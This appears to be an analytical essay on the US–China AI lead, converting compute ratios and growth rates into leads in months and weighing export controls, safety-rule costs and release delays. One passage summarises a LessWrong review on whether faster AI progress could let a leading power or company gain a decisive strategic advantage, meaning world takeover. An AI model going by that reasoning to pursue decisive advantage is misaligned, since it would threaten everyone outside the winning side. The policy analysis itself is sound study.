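The 2.7% is a poor measure, though. It compares Arena ratings of 1,503 and 1,464, which, like chess ratings, have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to both would shrink the gap to 1.6% without changing either model. Ordinary benchmarks have a ceiling, so scores converge as the best models approach 100%, even if their abilities don't.

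Gundlach and colleagues found mixed evidence. The gap between the best model and the best one at a fixed low price narrowed on a knowledge benchmark. But when they used parameter count as a stand-in for training compute, the gap looked constant or growing, and they call these data inconclusive. Their argument also assumes that models learn to predict a fixed body of human text. Reinforcement learning lets models acquire skills that the text doesn't contain, and nobody has shown that those skills have a similar floor.

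Whitfill and colleagues' power law for task length implies the opposite. With an elasticity of 0.454, ten times the effective compute gives a time horizon 2.8 times as long, at any scale. If the compute ratio grows, the ratio of task lengths grows too. The same gap in effective compute could therefore come to make almost no difference to text prediction but a large difference to the length of task a model can finish alone.

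Competition may also magnify small differences. Gundlach and colleagues point out that in adversarial settings an opponent looks for situations its rival has never encountered, so a slightly better system can win most of the time, much as a slightly faster runner wins most races. A lag of several months may soon matter little to a follower that wants a cheap model to answer questions, but it could matter far more to one that has to defend its computers against the leader's best model.

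## What published arguments assume about the lead

Published claims about the American lead in AI usually give a compute ratio, a number of months, or both, but rarely the growth rates that connect them. Solving the constant-case formula for G shows that if a ratio R is worth T years, compute must be multiplying by R^(1/T) every year.

AI Futures Project expects Chinese AI to trail by three to six months through 2028, and Astral Codex Ten puts the American lead at one to two years. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes a lead of 12 to 24 months if Washington tightens its controls, and cites a study estimating that America would then have about 11 times China's compute. Lennart Heim's RAND commentary and Barath Harithas's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, give compute ratios but no lead in months. The table applies three sets of growth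 rates to each ratio.

| Claim by | Compute ratio | Months claimed | Months if both grow 5x | Months if both grow 2x | Forward lead if the follower grows 2.9x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (largest projects) | 1.5–2 | 3–6 | 3–5 | 7–12 | 5–8 |
| Astral Codex Ten (national totals) | 10 | 12–24 | 17 | 40 | 26 |
| Anthropic (national totals, tighter controls) | 11 | 12–24 | 18 | 42 | 27 |
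| RAND (national totals) | 6.4–10 | none | 14–17 | 32–40 | 21–26 |
| CSIS (number of chips) | 3.1 | none | 8 | 20 | 13 |

### Why five times the compute gives only three to six months

AI Futures Project starts from a national compute ratio of five, but its forecast depends on the largest single project in each country. It assumes that China starts pooling its chips in 2026 and has two-thirds of them in one national project by 2027, while American chips remain divided among companies. The Chinese project would then have 10% of the world's compute and the leading American company 15–20%, a ratio of 1.5 to 2. That ratio represents a lead of three to six months if compute grows 4x to 5x a year, which is about how fast the compute used in the largest training runs grows.

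By the same paper's estimates for OpenAI and DeepSeek, the compute ratio between leading companies would be 5 to 10 without pooling, and the lead would be 12 to 17 months. Assuming pooling therefore shortens the lead by nine to twelve months. Pooling does not seem to have happened so far. In late 2026, 80,000 Hours still described the Chinese industry as a mix of technology giants and a handful of start-ups. The measured lag is close to the forecast anyway, but copying and distillation are likelier reasons than pooling.

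The authors also expect the gap to stay the same size. Their estimates of Chinese spending and chip costs imply that America adds about 6.4 times as much compute a year as China. If that continued, the stock ratio would drift from 5 to 6.4, adding less than three months to the lead at 3x annual growth. Astral Codex Ten reports a roughly tenfold ratio in yearly additions from IFP's 2026 projection with smuggling. At that rate, the stock ratio would drift to 10, adding between seven and eight months.

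Their longer-run forecast is more sensitive to differences in growth. If the controls are poorly enforced, they expect a slight lead in 2027 to shrink to almost nothing by 2030. A Chinese project whose rival starts with 1.5 to 2 times as much compute could close the gap in three years by growing its compute 14% to 26% a year faster. That difference is smaller than the uncertainty in most estimates of either side's growth.

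### What safety rules would cost

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimated how much American safety regulation would reduce a tenfold compute advantage. He guessed that testing a model for dangerous abilities would cost a developer about $25 million, a thousandth or less of the cost of training GPT-6. With complexity, staff and delay included, people at AI companies suggested 1%. He added another 1% for rules that might come later, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. Together, these costs would reduce the tenfold advantage to about 9.8.

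A 2% loss of compute shortens the lead by five days at 5x growth and eleven days at 2x. The loss happens once, so it doesn't accumulate. Alexander considers the possibility that he is wrong by a factor of ten and that ten such rules arrive together. Ten successive cost increases of 10% would cut the ratio to 3.9 and a 17-month lead to 10 months, and that loss is no longer trivial.

Delay is harder to fit into his calculation. A rule that holds up a training run for a month reduces the forward lead by a month, whatever the compute ratio, though it may cost almost nothing in dollars. The 9.8 figure is reasonable for rules that require disclosure and testing alongside development, but a mandatory waiting period needs a separate estimate in months.

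Alexander compares these costs with selling advanced chips to China, which IFP projected would reduce America's advantage in compute added per year from as much as 31x to about 1.7x. If the leader starts with ten times the follower's compute and grows its stock 2.3x in a year, but adds only 1.7 times as much as the follower, the stock ratio falls from 10 to 2.7 in that year and the backward lead falls from 33 months to 14. Licensed sales have so far been much too small to have such an effect.

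### Anthropic's scenarios for 2028

An 11x compute ratio represents a 12-month lead if compute grows 11x a year, 18 months if it grows 5x, and 24 months if it grows 3.3x. Eighteen months is the middle of Anthropic's range. With compute growing 5x a year, the lead drops to 11 months, just below the range, if algorithms also improve 3x a year and spread to China immediately. Anthropic expects algorithms to spread less freely. It argues that discovering better ones takes experiments, which need compute, so the side with more compute also gains an advantage in algorithms.

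Anthropic's scenario has the American lead growing in 2028 and China matching that year's American models in 2029 or 2030. That delay is a forward lead, and it is about as long as the scenario's backward lead, the 12 to 24 months by which it puts American models ahead. The two would be equal if the lead were constant. If Chinese compute grew 2.9x a year and American compute 4.8x, a backward lead of 12 to 24 months would correspond to a forward lead of 18 to 35 months. The scenario therefore either understates the forward lead or is wrong that the lead is growing.

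In the other scenario, the US government leaves the loopholes open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic gives no compute ratio for this scenario, so readers can't check how much of the difference between the scenarios comes from chips and how much from distillation.

80,000 Hours similarly substitutes the current lag for the time China will need to catch up. It reports that China's best models score as well as American ones did six and a half months ago, then tells readers to expect today's American capabilities from China in about six months. scaling01 treated the current lag and the catch-up time separately. It projected that China would match Mythos Preview 8.6 to 8.8 months after its launch on the trends of Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI, the two Chinese developers it examined, and 11 months after launch on the national trend.

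### Total compute, and the strategy of concentrating it

Heim expected Chinese models to match American ones in 2025 and thought this would matter little. He compared AI systems to employees, arguing that a country with ten times the compute can put ten times as many to work in drug discovery, logistics or AI research, even if a rival's best model is just as good. In his chart, the United States has 77% of compute and China has 12%, a ratio of 6.4, which he rounds up to "roughly 10 times" in the text.

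The claim about AI workers compares the two countries on one date, so it doesn't depend on growth, but how long the advantage lasts does. If China's compute grew 2.9x a year, it would take China about two years to run as many AI workers as America does today. At 1.4x a year, it would take almost seven. Heim's prediction that the two countries' models would be equal was wrong, at least on Epoch AI's index, where the lag has never been shorter than four months. That makes his argument that total compute matters somewhat less urgent but does not contradict it.

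Harithas argues nearly the opposite, that national totals matter less than whether China can give one laboratory enough chips. He counts 14.3 million AI chips in the United States at the end of 2025 and 4.6 million in China, leaving out smuggled chips and those rented abroad. That ratio of about three understates the gap in computing power because the American chips are better. Heim estimated that replacing 100,000 Nvidia B200s would take 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips. If American chips were on average three times as powerful, the ratio of computing power would be about nine.

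Harithas expects China to respond by streamlining its bureaucracy, concentrating compute, hiding both its strengths and its weaknesses, and looking for technologies that avoid the controls. He thinks China can match American training runs for now by concentrating compute, but that this will fail when one model needs millions of chips, perhaps by 2030.

The date when a matching run would need every chip in China depends on how fast the country's stock grows. The chips reported for GPT-6 Astra equal about 250,000 H100e, or 9% of the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk attributed to China. If the compute in the largest training clusters grows 3.6x a year and China's stock grows 1.4x, a matching run would need the whole stock after 2.6 years. If the stock instead grows 2.5x a year, that would take 6.6 years. In practice, China would reach the limit sooner, since no country can give all its chips to one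 run.

Deliberate secrecy could make any measurement of the lead unreliable. Harithas warns that the United States might discover major Chinese advances only one or two years after they happen, which is longer than the measured lag. Such a delay is more plausible for factories and data centres than for models, which Chinese companies have tended to release quickly. But Anthropic reports that Chinese developers are beginning to keep their best models private.

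### Whether leads in months survive faster progress

The same lead in months is a larger gap when progress is faster. At present rates, the average Chinese lag of seven months corresponds to about a fivefold gap in effective compute. If progress ran ten times as fast and the follower stayed seven months behind, the gap would be several millionfold. Some people who expect AI to automate AI research conclude that a lead of a few months could become decisive.

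The backward lead would stay constant only if the follower went through the same acceleration after a delay equal to the lead, when its own models became good enough to speed up its research.

*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* is a partial retraction by a contributor to the forum LessWrong. DSA, or decisive strategic advantage, means enough superiority to take over the world. The contributor had argued that a 30-year technological lead would have been enough for this during and after the Industrial Revolution. The contributor had also argued that if AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough, and that leads of that length are common. The mistake was to treat a lead measured in secret ideas as a lead in time.

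In the contributor's model, each project makes progress in proportion to the number of ideas it can use. If every project keeps its ideas secret, the leader's advantage in ideas grows while its lead in time stays the same. But if most new ideas are public, they advance both projects equally and the lead in time shrinks. For example, if the leader has 100 ideas that the follower lacks and the follower gains 100 ideas a year, the lead is one year. If the follower instead gains 1,000 a year because public research has sped up, the same 100 ideas amount to a lead of about five weeks, and the leader would need 1,000 secret ideas to stay a year ahead.

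Theft could shorten the lead further, because better AI may make it easier to break into a rival's computers and copy its code or models. The main reply in the discussion under the review is that leaks and spying also depend on people and institutions, which won't speed up tenfold. If a secret still took a year to leak, it would protect much more progress than it does today. The contributor agreed but was unsure whether this would outweigh the shrinking of the lead.

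Another reply, from AI Futures Project, is that stolen models still need chips to run on. In its scenario, China steals algorithms and finished models but never quite closes the gap. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would briefly catch up by copying the leader's best model, but it could run only a tenth as many copies to help build the next one. Stricter secrecy also has a drawback, because AI Futures Project expects that many researchers would quit if a government isolated them on a military base.

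A company that keeps its discoveries secret gives up revenue, and competitors that sell theirs may overtake it. According to the review, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that a major power could gain a decisive lead in less and less time as progress accelerates, but not that a single company could.

The record since 2023 is compatible with either side. The Chinese lag has stayed at around seven months on average while the doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete fell from seven months to about four. This modest acceleration did not clearly shorten the lag, and nobody has observed a tenfold acceleration. It is reasonable to assume a constant lead for the next year or two, but there is little basis for assuming one for a period when AI does most of the research.

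### The argument for export controls

Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them "the single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Export controls give the United States useful time only if they lower China's compute growth, that growth stays lower, compute determines capability, and the United States can use the extra months.

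The best objection to the claim that export controls lower growth is that much of the slowdown has other causes. In Epoch AI's preferred fit, the growth of Chinese training runs slowed in October 2021, a year before the first chip ban. The method may have misdated the change, but the trend is poor evidence that the ban caused it. Limited capital may also have slowed growth. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the shortage of compute at Chinese labs to both limited capital and controls. It reports that Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

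In AI Futures Project's figures, the higher cost attributed to sanctions accounts for only roughly a quarter of the 6.4-fold difference in compute bought, measured on a logarithmic scale. That quarter equals about three and a half months at 5x growth. The fourfold difference in spending accounts for the rest.

Supporters can reply that a company that cannot buy the chips it wants has less reason to raise money for them. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who said the effect of supplying American chips to China would be "huge, really huge". On this view, the controls also cause part of the fourfold difference in spending, and a quarter is a lower bound.

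China can also retaliate. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* quotes Kyle Chan of Brookings, who points out that Beijing can restrict rare earths and that American data centres rely on Chinese components. Such retaliation would slow the leader as well as the follower, and the lead depends on both. Washington still tightened the rules on rented chips in November. Controls probably slow China, but how much they do so is much less certain.

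### Whether the slower growth lasts

Even supporters of the controls expect them to lose their effect. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra called hardware an American advantage "for the next several years". Alexander reports that Chinese planners expect catching up in chip production to take about ten years. The AI Futures Project thinks China could make large numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if enforcement stays mediocre, and in the late 2030s if it becomes strict.

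Harithas thinks China may find a way round the controls sooner. He notes that SMIC made 7-nanometre chips in 2022 with older machines, which experts had not expected, and that China became the leading maker of electric cars without first mastering petrol engines. He also cites reports that Huawei was testing its own extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine and aimed for mass production in 2027. In a more recent and more detailed 2026 study of Huawei, Epoch AI expects no such machine until after 2030.

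A compute lead can outlast the controls that helped create it. Suppose the leader starts with five times the follower's compute and grows it 3x a year for five years, while controls hold the follower to 2x a year. The leader then has about 38 times the follower's compute. If the controls stop working, and the follower's compute grows 4x a year while the leader's grows 2x, the follower still needs more than five years to catch up.

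Whether the lead lasts long enough depends on when AI reaches the capabilities that matter. AI Futures Project expects the crucial period in 2027 and 2028, and concedes that China would be in a strong position if that period came in the 2030s. Someone who expects slower progress should value export controls less and worry more about the Chinese industry the controls may be helping to build.

### Whether compute determines capability

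The Next Web reports that the United States has 23 times as much private investment in AI as China, yet its best model's Arena rating is less than 3% higher. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because private investment isn't compute and percentage gaps between Arena ratings mean little. A better objection is that the follower can compete where compute matters less. Alexander describes a Chinese plan to accept models one or two years behind and put them into factories, robots and drones faster than the United States does.

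Heim answers part of this by arguing that using AI throughout an economy also takes chips, so a country short of compute can't deploy it everywhere. But the small models that control a robot or a drone need far less compute than a frontier system.

Talent is the other possible substitute. AI Futures Project argues that China's larger population would give it at most two to four times as much research talent. In the project's model, a thousandfold increase in the number of researchers, all as good as the best humans, speeds up progress only 25-fold because experiments need compute. The project concludes that a two- to fourfold advantage barely matters, but this doesn't follow from its numbers. If speed rises as a constant power of talent and a thousandfold increase gives 25x, a fourfold increase gives about 1.9x. The true effect would be smaller if much of the 25x came from the researchers'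 quality, and larger if the shortage of compute only became severe with far more researchers.

Doubling the speed of algorithmic progress would be a large advantage if the results stayed in China. The paper's better argument is that algorithms leak, so neither country can keep that advantage for long. But leaks also help the side with less compute. Compute therefore seems to determine roughly how far ahead the leader could be without copying, and copying determines how much of that lead remains.

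### Whether the months gained are usable

Several people in Washington told Qian that stricter controls would make the United States more comfortable with slowing down. Qian doubts that any lead will feel long enough, because the fear of losing to China does not depend mainly on measured capability. Each new Chinese success, in robots or energy for example, becomes a reason not to slow down. According to Kumari, President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", a view that leaves none of the lead available for slowing down. If Qian is right, tighter controls would lengthen the lead without making anyone more willing to use it for safety.

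One reply is that Anthropic also values the lead for other purposes, such as setting international norms and negotiating with China from a stronger position, which do not require anyone to slow down. Another is Anthropic's argument that a close race would make companies and governments more reluctant to take precautions. This is plausible, but a long lead still might not encourage caution.

The other reply is that slowing down would shorten the lead by less than the length of the slowdown. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States. It calls this "drafting", after cyclists who ride in the shelter of the leader. If American companies held each new model back for six months before release, Chinese developers would also have to wait six more months to learn from it. Progress inside the American companies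 would continue, so the real gap might not shrink. ChinaTalk judges that limits on compute or on automated research would shorten the lead but probably not eliminate it.

That reply works best for delays in release. Amodei has asked Congress for a different kind of delay, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help build its successor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If each wait delayed the next model by its full length and Chinese developers did not slow at all, a lead of six to 12 months would cover two to six model generations. Drafting would raise that number, and other research that continued during the wait would raise it further. Policymakers could use the estimate to decide in advance how many such waits they would accept before the lead became too short.
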